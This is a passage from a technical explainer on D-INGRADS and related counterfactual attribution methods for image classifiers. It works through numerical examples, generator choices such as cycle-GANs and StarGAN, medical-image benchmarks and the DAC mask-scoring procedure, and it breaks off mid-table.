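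Input times gradient is exact for the logits of a ReLU network without biases, but D-INGRADS isn't, because its baseline is another image and neurons can switch on or off between the two. Suppose a single neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the counterfactual is $(2, 1)$ and the real image is $(1, 2)$. The neuron's output is 1 on the counterfactual and 0 on the real image. The gradient at the counterfactual is $(1, -1)$, so input times gradient gives scores of 2 and −1, which add up to the correct total of 1. The difference between the images is also $(1, -1)$, so D-INGRADS gives scores of 1 and 1, which add up to 2 even though the output changes by only 1. D-INGRADS is exact only if the gradient stays the same between the two images, for example because the same neurons are active throughout.

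### The three-pixel example with a counterfactual

In the three-pixel example, the logit of class $j$ minus the logit of class $i$ is $g = 2 - 4p_1 + 0 \cdot p_2 + p_3$, and the real image is $(1, 0.2, 1)$. Suppose a generator produces the counterfactual $(0, 0.8, 1)$. The generator has removed the bright mark at $p_1$, which was the evidence for class $i$, left the background pixel $p_3$ unchanged, and brightened $p_2$, which does not affect the classifier's output. At the counterfactual, $g = 3$ and the probability of class $j$ is 0.953, up from 0.269. The slope of the sigmoid there is $0.953 \times 0.047 = 0.045$.

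| | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Counterfactual image | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Difference, $x_C - x_R$ | −1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gradient of class-$j$ probability at $x_C$ | −0.181 | 0 | 0.045 |
| **D-INGRADS** | **0.181** | **0** | **0** |
| Residual | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Input times gradient on $x_C$, class $j$ | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |

Only D-INGRADS singles out $p_1$. The residual, which is the absolute difference without any gradient, also gives $p_2$ a high score. Input times gradient on the counterfactual gives the decisive pixel a score of zero, because removing the mark set that pixel to zero. It scores only the background pixel, which is the same in both images.

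The two factors in the product remove different errors. The difference is zero wherever the images agree, so an unchanged pixel gets no score, however steep the gradient is there. The gradient is zero wherever the classifier doesn't respond, so an unnecessary change by the generator gets no score either. For example, if the generator redrew the whole background in a way that the classifier ignores, the residual would highlight the whole background, but D-INGRADS would not.

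The score for $p_3$ is zero because $p_3$ didn't change, so it can't explain why the classifier treats the two images differently. The classifier still uses $p_3$, since setting it to zero in the counterfactual would lower the probability of class $j$ from 0.953 to 0.881. The map therefore has a narrower scope than an ordinary heatmap and doesn't show everything the classifier uses.

An unchanged pixel can also determine how much a change elsewhere matters. If an output is the product $p_1 p_3$ and only $p_1$ changes, the size of the effect depends on $p_3$, and there is no effect when $p_3$ is zero. D-INGRADS attributes the whole effect to $p_1$, so its map does not show this dependence.

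### Which image to take the gradient at

The probability of class $j$ rises by 0.684 between the two images, but D-INGRADS attributes only 0.181 to $p_1$, about a quarter of that. With the gradient at the real image instead, $p_1$ would get $4 \times 0.197 = 0.786$, which is 15% too much. The estimate from the counterfactual is low because the classifier's probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 there, which makes their gradients smaller.

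In this example, the choice of image at which to take the gradient only rescales the map. With two classes and a linear logit difference, the gradients at the two images are proportional, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. In a deep network, the ranking can also change, because different neurons are active on the two images.

A neuron might detect a feature by computing $\text{ReLU}(p - 0.5)$, where $p$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The neuron then outputs 0.5 with the feature and 0 without it. If the feature is evidence for class $j$, the neuron's output is added to $f_j$, so $f_j$ rises by 0.5 when the generator draws the feature in. If the feature is evidence for class $i$, the output is subtracted from $f_j$, so $f_j$ also rises by 0.5 when the generator deletes the feature.

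| Change made by the generator | True rise in $f_j$ | Score, gradient at $x_C$ | Score, gradient at $x_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a class-$j$ feature | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Deletes a class-$i$ feature | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient at the counterfactual can miss features the generator has removed, and the gradient at the real image can miss features it has added. D-INGRADS uses the gradient at the counterfactual, so it should be better at finding features of the new class than lost features of the old one. It found the deleted mark in the three-pixel example only because that classifier has no neurons that switch off. In a real network, many neurons respond to each region, and one feature often replaces another in the same place, so the gradient will rarely miss a change completely.

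Eckstein and colleagues choose $x_C$ as the expansion point without arguing for it. One reason against it is that a network produced $x_C$, and a classifier may behave less predictably on a generated image than on a real one. Averaging the gradients at the two images would take little computation. The average gives the correct 0.5 in both rows of the table. For $p_1$ in the three-pixel example, it gives 0.483, which is closer to 0.684 than 0.181 is but not as close as 0.786.

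### Which class and which output

With two classes, it doesn't matter whether one differentiates the probability of class $i$ or of class $j$, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Their gradients therefore differ only in sign, which the absolute value removes. With more classes the choice matters, and the formula in the paper may compare $j$ with the wrong class.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, one can rewrite the earlier formula for the gradient of a probability as a weighted sum of comparisons between pairs of classes:

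$$\nabla P_j = P_j \sum_c P_c\,(\nabla S_j - \nabla S_c)$$

Each class $c$ other than $j$ contributes a comparison between its logit and the logit of $j$, weighted by $P_j P_c$. Classes that are still likely at the counterfactual therefore get much more weight than classes that the generator has made very unlikely. A good counterfactual makes class $i$ very unlikely, so the comparison between $i$ and $j$ gets very little weight.

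Suppose the probabilities at the counterfactual are 0.01 for $i$, 0.90 for $j$ and 0.09 for a third class $k$. The comparison of $j$ with $i$ has weight $0.90 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, and the comparison of $j$ with $k$ has weight $0.90 \times 0.09 = 0.081$, which is nine times as large. The map therefore mostly shows what separates $j$ from $k$, even though it is meant to explain the difference between $i$ and $j$.

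For example, suppose the generator changes two pixels, $a$ and $b$, from 0 to 1. Changing $a$ lowers the logit of class $i$ by 6, and changing $b$ lowers the logit of class $k$ by 2. The real image has probabilities of 0.72 for $i$, 0.16 for $j$ and 0.12 for $k$, so the classifier correctly assigns it to class $i$.

| Output differentiated at $x_C$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class $j$ (D-INGRADS) | 0.054 | 0.162 |
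| Probability of class $i$ | 0.059 | 0.002 |
| Logit of $j$ minus logit of $i$ | 6 | 0 |

D-INGRADS ranks $b$ first, with three times the score of $a$. But copying $a$ back from the real image raises the probability of class $i$ from 0.01 to 0.80 and changes the classification from $j$ to $i$. Copying $b$ back leaves the image in class $j$ and slightly lowers the probability of $i$. Eckstein and colleagues use the map to choose which pixels to copy back, so the wrong ranking would matter in practice.

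How often this happens depends on the classifier. One of their data sets has only two classes, so no third class can interfere, but the synapse data set has six and MNIST has ten. They accept a counterfactual if class $j$ has a probability of at least 0.8, but they don't require class $i$ to be the runner-up. For example, an image of a dopamine synapse could become a convincing acetylcholine synapse that still looks a little like a GABA synapse.

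Differentiating the probability of class $i$ at the counterfactual mostly avoids the problem, as the second row of the table shows. Exchanging $i$ and $j$ in the formula gives the comparison of $i$ with $j$ a weight of $P_i P_j$ and the comparison of $i$ with $k$ a weight of $P_i P_k$, and $j$ is far more likely than $k$. Funke Lab evaluates its later version of integrated gradients at the class of the real image, but that method averages gradients along a whole path, so this calculation doesn't directly apply to it.

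The most direct solution is to differentiate the difference between the two logits, $S_j - S_i$. This difference doesn't depend on the other classes, and its gradient doesn't shrink when the classifier is certain. In the three-pixel example, $p_1$ gets a score of 4, which equals the change in $g$ from −1 to 3. The probability of class $j$ is still the better choice for explaining why the image is in class $j$ rather than in any other class. In that case $b$ should get some credit, because without it the probability of $j$ would be only 0.57.

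### Contrasting outputs and contrasting inputs

Language models have this problem with many more classes, because at each step they score every word or word fragment in a vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, distinguish *contrastive* explanations of a model's word choice from counterfactual ones. In a contrastive explanation, the input stays the same and the question is why the model predicted one word, the target, instead of another, the foil.

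The contrastive version takes the gradient of the target's output minus the foil's output and multiplies it by the unchanged input. For example, GPT-2 continues the text "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary input times gradient usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

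Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to find the deciding word in twelve kinds of sentence, then checked whether explanations of GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, gave that word a high score. Overall, the contrastive explanations identified the deciding word better than the ordinary ones, which didn't always beat random scores. The test assumes that the models also rely on the deciding word, which is plausible for sentences this simple but not certain.

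D-INGRADS contrasts the inputs, while Yin and Neubig contrast the outputs. One can use either idea alone or both together. To show what each contributes in the three-pixel example, let the logits be $S_i = 4p_1 + 5p_2$ and $S_j = 2 + p_3 + 5p_2$, so that $p_2$ raises both by the same amount and still has no effect on the decision. The table gives the absolute scores of $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, with the gradient always taken at the counterfactual.

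| Output | Gradient × $x_C$ | Gradient × $(x_C - x_R)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of $j$ | 0, 4, 1 | 0, 3, 0 |
| Logit of $j$ minus logit of $i$ | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Probability of $j$ | 0, 0, 0.045 | 0.181, 0, 0 |

Contrasting only the outputs removes $p_2$ but still gives the whole score to the unchanged background pixel. If only the inputs are contrasted, the background pixel drops out, but $p_2$ gets the whole score even though its change is irrelevant. If the logits had no common term, with $S_i = 4p_1$ and $S_j = 2 + p_3$, the D-INGRADS map for the logit of $j$ would be zero everywhere, because the only relevant change affects the logit of $i$. Finding $p_1$ therefore requires contrasting both the inputs and the outputs. Using the probability instead of the logit contrasts the outputs without an explicit subtraction, because softmax already compares the logits with each other.

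Yin and Neubig contrasted outputs because counterfactual methods may become intractable when the input is long and there are many possible foils. For a given input, subtracting one output from another takes almost no computation. D-INGRADS needs a second image and a generator that can make one for each pair of classes, but its baseline is an image of the other class rather than a blank image.

### Logits or probabilities in the experiments

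The rows of that table differ so much that it matters which output Eckstein and colleagues differentiated in their experiments. They define the outputs as probabilities, which would put their formula in the last row. But the tables of network layers in their appendix end with a linear layer with one output per class, and list no softmax after it. This is common practice when training with cross-entropy loss, as they did, because in the usual software the loss applies the softmax itself. The network alone therefore produces logits, and a softmax must be added after training to get probabilities for the attribution.

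The usage instructions for DAC, the published code, don't specify whether the gradient is taken of logits or probabilities. The command takes a network, a real and a "fake" image, and a class number for each image. The instructions for DAPI, the code of a later version, don't mention logits or probabilities either. The group's tutorial for its newer software passes the loaded classifier directly to the attribution routine, without mentioning a softmax. However, Funke Lab describes the classifier for that software as a function that returns a normalised score for each class, which would be consistent with probabilities.

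The paper's definition is the best evidence available, so the experiments more likely used probabilities than single logits. If they used single logits, the maps would have lacked the contrast between classes that the softmax supplies. It is hard to say how much this would have harmed the maps. Cross-entropy training neither encourages nor discourages a term that all logits share, so the size of that term may vary between networks. Anyone who reproduces the method should check which output the software differentiates, or use the difference between the two logits.

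### Storage formats

Ordinary input times gradient gives a different map when someone adds a constant to every image and corrects the network's biases to match, as Kindermans and colleagues showed. D-INGRADS gives the same map. If $m$ is the constant image, the difference is

$$(x_C + m) - (x_R + m) = x_C - x_R$$

and the gradient doesn't change either. It makes no difference whether $m$ is a uniform grey, a checkerboard or a drawing of a cat.

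Multiplying pixel values by a constant also leaves the product of difference and gradient unchanged, provided that the network's first-layer weights compensate. With values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every difference is 255 times as large and every gradient is 1/255 as large. A photographic negative reverses the sign of both, so the product is again unchanged. Storing $p_1$ as a negative removed it from the input-times-gradient map of the real image, but its D-INGRADS score stays at 0.181.

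This requires converting the counterfactual in the same way as the real image. A generator retrained on the converted images may produce a somewhat different counterfactual, which will change the map.

The invariance also fails for nonlinear conversions, such as the brightness curves that many image formats apply. Suppose a pixel brightens from 0.2 to 0.8 and its gradient is 1, so its score is 0.6. If the file stores the square of the brightness, the values are 0.04 and 0.64, and the difference is still 0.6. But near 0.8, the square changes 1.6 times as fast as the brightness, so the gradient with respect to the stored value is only 0.625, and the score falls to 0.375. The scores of pixels with other values can change by a different factor, so the ranking of pixels can change too.

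### What the absolute value hides

According to the first-order estimate, a positive score before the absolute value is taken means that the change in a pixel moved the image towards class $j$, and a negative score means that it moved the image away. A generator can make changes with negative scores by accident, as long as other changes outweigh them.

For example, suppose the generator in the three-pixel example had also darkened the background pixel from 1 to 0.5. Then $g$ would be 2.5 and the probability of class $j$ would be 0.924. The signed scores are 0.280 for $p_1$ and −0.035 for $p_3$. The D-INGRADS scores are 0.280 and 0.035, as if both changes had helped turn the image into class $j$.

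The classifier responds to both changes, so in that sense both scores are justified. But copying $p_3$ back from the real image to restore class $i$ raises the probability of class $j$ from 0.924 to 0.953. When choosing which pixels to copy, it would make sense to keep the sign and rank the positive scores first.

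## Producing the counterfactual image

An unchanged pixel scores zero in D-INGRADS, so the generator determines which pixels can get a nonzero score. Suppose a classifier uses the cleft and the vesicles, the small sacs that hold the neurotransmitter, to distinguish acetylcholine synapses from dopamine synapses. If the generator turns one kind into the other by redrawing only the cleft, the map leaves out the vesicles.

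An empty area in the map can therefore mean either that the classifier does not use that area or that the generator did not change it. Telling which requires comparing the two images.

### One cycle-GAN for each pair of classes

Nobody has a picture of the same synapse releasing a different neurotransmitter, so the generator has to learn without matched examples. Eckstein and colleagues use a cycle-GAN, an architecture that Zhu and colleagues published in 2017 for such cases. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

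A cycle-GAN has two of each. The generator $G_{i \to j}$ turns images of class $i$ into images of class $j$, and $G_{j \to i}$ does the reverse. The discriminators $D_i$ and $D_j$ learn to output 1 for real images of their class and 0 for generated ones. For an image $x$ of class $i$, the generators try to minimise

$$\big(D_j(G_{i \to j}(x)) - 1\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big\|G_{j \to i}(G_{i \to j}(x)) - x\big\|_1$$

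A matching expression applies to images of class $j$. The double bars denote the sum of absolute pixel differences, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The first term drives changes to the image, because the generator can lower its loss by altering anything the discriminator finds untypical of class $j$. The second term, the cycle-consistency loss, preserves the rest by penalizing differences between the original image and the result of translating it to class $j$ and back. For example, if the generator rotated every synapse to a standard position, the reverse translation couldn't recover the original orientations. Eckstein and colleagues therefore expect orientation, lighting and background to stay the same.

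However, the cycle-consistency loss doesn't require the change to be small. For example, swapping black and white in the whole image is perfectly reversible, so only the discriminator discourages it. Eckstein and colleagues leave out any penalty on the difference between $x_R$ and $x_C$, arguing that searches in the style of Wachter and colleagues end in a compromise between staying close to the original, changing the class and looking real. Instead, they encourage small changes by using a residual network as the generator, since it can easily learn to return its input unchanged.

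The cycle-consistency loss can also encourage the generator to leave a faint trace of an object it should remove. Removing the object completely destroys the information needed to reconstruct the original image, so a trace too weak for the discriminator to detect would lower the loss. The trace could also get a score in the map if the classifier responds to it.

The discriminators judge patches of 70 by 70 pixels rather than the whole image. That should be enough for a cleft, but in one of the synthetic data sets the classifier must decide whether an image of 128 by 128 pixels contains an odd or an even number of triangles. No single patch shows the total, so the discriminator can hardly penalise a wrong number. The successful translations in that data set may be largely due to the next step.

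### Keeping only the translations that work

After training, Eckstein and colleagues translate every image into every other class and run the classifier on the results. They reject a pair if the classifier gives the counterfactual a probability below 0.8 for class $j$.

The classifier is first used at this step. The cycle-GAN learns from the same training images but independently of the classifier, so its changes can't be tailored to the classifier's quirks. However, it may leave unchanged a faint regularity that the classifier relies on, if the discriminators never picked it up. Then either the classifier still predicts class $i$ and the pair is discarded, or other changes outweigh it and the regularity gets zero attribution.

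The filter checks how the counterfactual is classified, but not whether it looks real or resembles the original. Eckstein and colleagues don't report how many pairs they rejected, though they warn that translation could fail for a large fraction of images. A rejected image gets no map, so they consider the method unsuitable when every image needs an explanation.

They also warn that the surviving pairs may be a biased sample. If 70% of acetylcholine synapses were recognisable by their clefts and 30% by their vesicles, and the generator had learned to change only clefts, nearly all the accepted pairs would come from the 70%. Even a perfect attribution method would then make the class appear to depend on the cleft alone.

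GANs are prone to this because of *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few of the varieties in the data. Funke Lab describe a stage in their later work when everything they generated looked the same, regardless of the input.

### Cost and range

Training one cycle-GAN took about five days on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Each cycle-GAN translates between two classes in both directions, so $N$ classes need $N(N-1)/2$ of them. The ten MNIST digits needed 45, the six neurotransmitters 15 and the two synthetic data sets 4, for a total of 64 cycle-GANs and roughly 320 GPU-days. Computing all the attributions and masks took about 15 GPU-days.

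Faster hardware shortens the five days of training per pair but doesn't reduce the number of pairs. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need 499,500 cycle-GANs, which would take about 6,800 years to train on that card. Most of those pairs wouldn't work, because the two classes have to look fairly similar. Eckstein and colleagues doubt that anyone could usefully translate an image of a mouse into one of a tree. This restriction matters less than the training time, since people mostly ask what separates two classes when the classes are hard to tell apart.

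### Real images and altered pixels

In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) list three properties of a good counterfactual baseline: the classifier should put it in the desired class, it should look like the training data, and it should relate to the image being explained. A black image has none of these properties.

A real image of the other class has the first two properties and needs no generator. Goyal and colleagues (2019) used real images, searching a pair for a feature that changes the model's decision when copied from one image to the other. Wang and Vasconcelos also used real images in their 2020 method, SCOUT. But two unrelated photographs differ greatly almost everywhere, so multiplying the gradient by their difference no longer singles out any part of the image.

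Zhuo and Ge show the consequence with handwritten digits. They shift a 1 to various positions and explain it by comparing it with 7s. The stroke that would turn the 1 into a 7 belongs at its top left, so the highlighted area should move with the digit, but it doesn't when they use real 7s as baselines.

Direct optimisation of the pixels has the opposite problem. The result relates closely to the original but often isn't realistic, and it may be an adversarial example, in which an imperceptible change flips the classification. A little arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose that the gradient of the logit difference has an average absolute value of 0.05 over the 16,384 pixels of a synapse image, whose values run from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that favours class $j$ then raises the logit difference by about

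$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 16{,}384 \approx 8.2$$

if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way. That can take class $j$ from a probability of 2% to 98%, and the altered image would easily pass the 0.8 filter.

An adversarial example is a poor counterfactual for D-INGRADS in particular. In this example, the difference between the two images has the same size at every pixel, so the D-INGRADS map is the saliency map of the altered image multiplied by 0.01, and the second image adds no information about where the classes differ.

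Zhuo and Ge also optimise pixels, but their target is the network's internal representation of a real image from the other class. They claim all three properties for the result, but acknowledge that their optimisation follows adversarial attack methods without the usual limit on the size of the change. Their objective has no term that measures realism, so the claim depends on how well the method performs in tests.

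### Generators that cover more than one pair

Funke Lab's *QuAC* (2024), short for Quantitative Attribution with Counterfactuals, succeeds the 2021 method. It replaces the collection of cycle-GANs with one StarGAN, a generator that takes the target class as an input and learns its appearance from reference images, so the number of networks no longer grows with the number of class pairs. The StarGAN also has to keep the original image recoverable, but it still makes unnecessary changes. In one example, it altered a cell membrane in a way that was irrelevant to the class. *QuAC* sometimes had to generate several candidates before the classifier assigned one to the target class, and it converted a majority of the paper's synapses.

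Another approach moves the search from the pixels to a compressed version of the image. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, encode the image as a short list of numbers $z$, from which a generative model $G$ can redraw it. They then adjust $z$ in small steps,

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until the classifier's output $f$ reaches a target. The step size is $\eta$. This is an adversarial attack in all but one respect. By the chain rule, the gradient for $z$ is the pixel gradient multiplied by the rate at which the drawn image changes with $z$. Pixel patterns that the model can't draw therefore drop out, including most of the invisible noise that makes up adversarial examples.

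Unlike a cycle-GAN, this search follows the classifier's own gradient, so it is more likely to find whatever the classifier responds to. But it introduces its own error, because the model that redraws the image never reproduces the original perfectly. Goldwasser and Hooker show a handwritten 6 that their classifier mistook for a 0, giving 6 a probability of 0.15. Redrawing the digit without any search raised this to 0.27, and the finished counterfactual reached 0.70, so more than a fifth of the total rise came from the redrawing. With face photographs, some redrawn images had a different profile, eyes or hair. The difference $x_C - x_R$ includes these redrawing errors.

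### Measurements on medical images

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the choice of second image matters, using brain scans with tumours, chest X-rays with collapsed lungs, and manometry, which records pressure in the gullet during swallowing. Some swallowing disorders show up as missing pressure, so a black baseline can look like the disease itself.

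Two methods generated a healthy version of each diseased image. The first used a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress the image into a code, then adjusted the code until the classifier was 99% confident that the decoded image was healthy or 50 steps had passed. The second used a diffusion model to add noise to the image and then remove it while steering towards the healthy class, without consulting the classifier. On one modern GPU, training took about half an hour to an hour for each VAE and 11 to 41 hours for each diffusion model. These models had to learn only one target class.

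The changes per pixel were 1.7 to 5.4 times as large inside the region marked as diseased as outside it. But the rest of the image is much bigger, so most of the total change still fell outside the region. The table shows the share of each map's total score that lay outside the marked region (lower is better). All the maps except the raw differences come from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between the two images.

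| Map | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference, VAE | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Raw difference, diffusion | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Gradients, black baseline | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Gradients, random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Gradients, VAE counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Gradients, 50 VAE counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
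| Gradients, 50 diffusion counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A random healthy image was a worse baseline than a black one on two of the three data sets, which supports Zhuo and Ge's point about unrelated baselines. Their own IG² did worse than the black baseline on all three, scoring 0.88, 0.96 and 0.91, although a rival group ran it. The gap between the raw differences and the gradient maps suggests that gradients discard many unnecessary changes. These maps use averaged gradients, though, and a single gradient, as in D-INGRADS, might do less well.

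Comparing the counterfactual with the redrawn original avoids the redrawing error, but the map then explains the redrawn image instead of the real one. Geiger and colleagues tried a version of this with their VAE and got 0.80, 0.96 and 0.84, clearly worse than with the real image.

The measure has a weakness, because the marked region shows where the disease is, but the classifier may be using something else. A separate test used healthy scans with artificial tumours inserted, so the original scan was an exact counterfactual. The maps got gradually worse as the baseline moved from the exact counterfactual through the generated ones to a black image. This test is better evidence that the quality of the counterfactual matters, because the difference between the two classes was known precisely.

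### Confining the change

Another way to avoid unnecessary changes is to restrict where the edit can be made. In *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, Carlyn and colleagues (2026) edit each image twice. The first edit changes the image's compressed code until the classification flips or 25 steps have passed. They add up the gradients from those steps and turn the sum into a mask. The second edit can change the code only inside that mask.

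The test used 100 images and changed zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) and sorrels into zebras. Without a mask, the edits flipped all 100 classifications, with a similarity of 0.74 between original and counterfactual. With the mask, they flipped 99, and the similarity rose to 0.95. Masking leaves the difference image nearly empty outside the mask, but if the mask misses a region that matters, the counterfactual won't show it.

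They also edited pixels directly inside a mask. These edits flipped 95 images and scored better on realism than the edits to the code (26.8 against 48.6, where lower is better), probably because they changed the photographs so little. Yet they left visible artefacts and produced little that looked like a change of animal. An edit can therefore score well on realism and still be close to an adversarial example.

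Not all of these methods go on to compute a gradient map of the difference.

| Source of the second image | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Cycle-GAN, StarGAN | Gradient attribution of the pixel difference |
| VAE or diffusion model (medical) | Gradient attribution of the pixel difference |
| Pixel optimisation in IG² | Gradient attribution along the path of the search |
| Real image (SCOUT) | Combination of three attribution maps, without the pixel difference |
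| Real image (Goyal and colleagues) | Search for features to swap, no attribution map |
| Latent-space attack | Scores for labelled attributes, not pixels |
| Localised edit | Serves as the explanation itself; the gradients only supply the mask |

Like D-INGRADS, the latent-space attack produces "importance scores", but Goldwasser and Hooker's scores measure how much the predicted value of an attribute, such as lipstick or facial hair, differs between the two images. This requires attribute labels, and nobody knows which attributes to label for synapses. Even for faces, the labels can be incomplete. When one counterfactual shortened a person's hair, the scores didn't reflect the change because hair length wasn't among the labels.

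### One counterfactual among several

A good counterfactual shows one way to change the class, and there may be others. Goldwasser and Hooker call this the Rashomon effect, in which several valid explanations of the same outcome can conflict.

If a classifier's logit difference is $g = 4(a + b) - 2$ and the pixels $a$ and $b$ are both 0 in the real image, the probability of class $j$ is 0.12. Brightening either pixel to 1 raises it to 0.88, so either resulting image would pass the filter. If the generator brightens $a$, D-INGRADS gives $a$ a score of 0.42 and $b$ a score of 0, although brightening $b$ instead would have raised the probability by the same amount.

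The usual response is to generate several counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues proposed this in 2020, with a method that searches for a diverse set. A cycle-GAN has no random input, so running it again returns the same image. A StarGAN can produce different counterfactuals from different reference images, a diffusion model from different noise, and a VAE from different latent codes.

In the medical tests, averaging over 50 counterfactuals instead of using one made almost no difference, as the last rows of the first table show. This doesn't settle whether averaging helps, because the VAE samples were small variations around a single solution and were very unlikely to include a different way of making the image healthy.

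Averaging also hides whether changing one pixel is enough to change the class or both must change. For the classifier above, where brightening either pixel is enough, averaging the maps from one counterfactual per pixel gives $a$ and $b$ 0.21 each. If the classifier is instead $g = 4(a + b) - 6$, only brightening both pixels changes the class, and the single possible counterfactual gives each pixel 0.42. The two maps look identical when each heatmap is scaled to its brightest pixel, so it is better to look at each counterfactual's map separately.

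Comparing pairs made from many originals can show how two classes differ in general, rather than what decided a single image. Different synapses may need different changes, so many pairs can reveal causes that one pair misses. But if the same generator made all the counterfactuals, mode collapse can remove the same cause from every pair.

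## From attribution map to scored mask, and what the tests found

A counterfactual image lets us test an attribution map by experiment. If the map correctly marks the changes that turned an acetylcholine synapse into a dopamine synapse, undoing only those changes should turn it back. Eckstein and colleagues therefore copy the highest-scoring region of the real image into the counterfactual and run the classifier on the result.

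### Building a hybrid image

The first step is to choose a threshold and keep every pixel with a score above it. These pixels form a *mask* $m$, an array with 1 for each pixel to copy and 0 for the rest. The *hybrid image* is

$$x_H = m \cdot x_R + (1 - m) \cdot x_C$$

with multiplication pixel by pixel. In the three-pixel example, the real image is $(1, 0.2, 1)$, the counterfactual is $(0, 0.8, 1)$, and D-INGRADS gives a nonzero score only to $p_1$. The mask is then $(1, 0, 0)$ and the hybrid is $(1, 0.8, 1)$. The classifier gives class $i$ a probability of 0.731 on this hybrid, up from 0.047 on the counterfactual. That is the same probability as on the real image, so restoring one pixel undoes the whole change of class.

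The pixels above the threshold are often scattered, so copying only those pixels would leave speckles. To smooth the mask, a morphological closing with a 10-pixel window fills small gaps between marked pixels, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 11 pixels softens the edges. After the blur, the mask also has values between 0 and 1, where the hybrid blends the two images.

A standard deviation of 11 pixels is large for these images. At the centre of a 10 by 10 pixel mask, the blurred value is only about 0.12, so the hybrid there is still 88% counterfactual. At the centre of a 30 by 30 pixel mask, the value is about 0.68. MNIST digits are only 28 by 28 pixels, so the same blur would spread a small mask over most of the digit. The paper gives no separate setting for MNIST. Perhaps 11 is instead the width of the blurring window, which would make the blur much weaker.

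### The smallest mask

Lowering the threshold enlarges the mask and restores more of the real image. The aim is to regain as much of the class-$i$ probability as possible with as few pixels as possible. The gain, which the paper calls the mask score, is

$$\Delta f(x_H) = f(x_H)_i - f(x_C)_i$$

Eckstein and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the size of the mask minus the gain, $|m| - \Delta f(x_H)$. The size has to be measured as a fraction of the image. If it were a number of pixels, a single pixel would add 1 to this difference, more than any gain could offset, and the best mask would always be empty.

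Suppose four thresholds give these results:

| Mask size | Gain | Size minus gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The rule selects the mask that covers 0.2 of the image. Enlarging the mask from 0.1 to 0.2 is worthwhile because it raises the gain by 0.3 for an extra 0.1 of area, while copying the rest of the image gains nothing.

The rule doesn't guarantee that the hybrid returns to class $i$. A mask with a size of 0.05 and a gain of 0.4 scores −0.35, while a mask with a size of 0.6 and a gain of 0.9 scores −0.3. The rule selects the smaller mask because its score is lower, even if class $j$ is still more probable than class $i$.

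The search also tests only the masks produced by thresholding a single map. A 128 by 128 image has $2^{16{,}384}$ possible masks, and the smallest one that restores the class may contain pixels that the map ranks far apart.

### The DAC score

One good mask shows that the top of the ranking is right. To judge the whole ranking, Eckstein and colleagues apply a series of thresholds, plot the gain against the mask size, and take the area under the curve. This area is the *DAC score*, where DAC stands for "discriminative attribution from counterfactuals". Joining the four points of the table by straight lines gives

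$$0.1 \times \frac{0 + 0.6}{2} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.6 + 0.9}{2} + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.03 + 0.075 + 0.72 = 0.825$$

The curve ends at the full mask, where the hybrid is the real image. A map that restored the class with almost no pixels would score close to the final gain, which is 0.9 here. If the classifier gave the real image a class-$i$ probability of 0.7 and the counterfactual 0.1, the final gain would be 0.6, and even an excellent map would usually score no higher. The DAC score is therefore suitable for comparing maps of the same image pairs, but much less suitable for comparing data sets or classifiers.

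If the gain rises in proportion to the area, the score is half the final gain. A map of random values should score roughly this, and in the experiments such maps scored between 0.41 and 0.54.

Random pixel scores are a weaker control than they seem because of the closing step. If every pixel has an independent random score and a tenth of the pixels are above the threshold, closing with a 10-by-10-pixel window fills more than 99% of the image. The mask goes from nearly empty to nearly full within a narrow range of thresholds, so the control's overall score mostly reflects a straight line between those two ends. Random patches of connected pixels would have been a harder control to beat.

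### Copying in the opposite direction

QuAC, the 2024 successor, copies in the opposite direction. According to Funke Lab, it cuts the masked region out of the generated image and pastes it into the real one, trying 100 thresholds for each attribution method. The hybrid is the final counterfactual, a real image with as little generated material as possible. Funke Lab's *So you've decided to use QuAC…*, an introduction for users, explains that the aim is to leave out the generator's unnecessary changes. In the 2021 procedure, such changes stay in the hybrid if they fall outside the mask.

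The two directions can also select different masks. Suppose two pixels, $a$ and $b$, are 0 in the real image and 1 in the counterfactual. A classifier with $g = 4(a+b) - 2$ predicts class $j$ if either pixel is bright, while one with $g = 4(a+b) - 6$ requires both. The table shows the result of copying only $a$.

| Classifier | Real $a$ into the counterfactual (2021) | Generated $a$ into the real image (QuAC) |
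|---|---|---|
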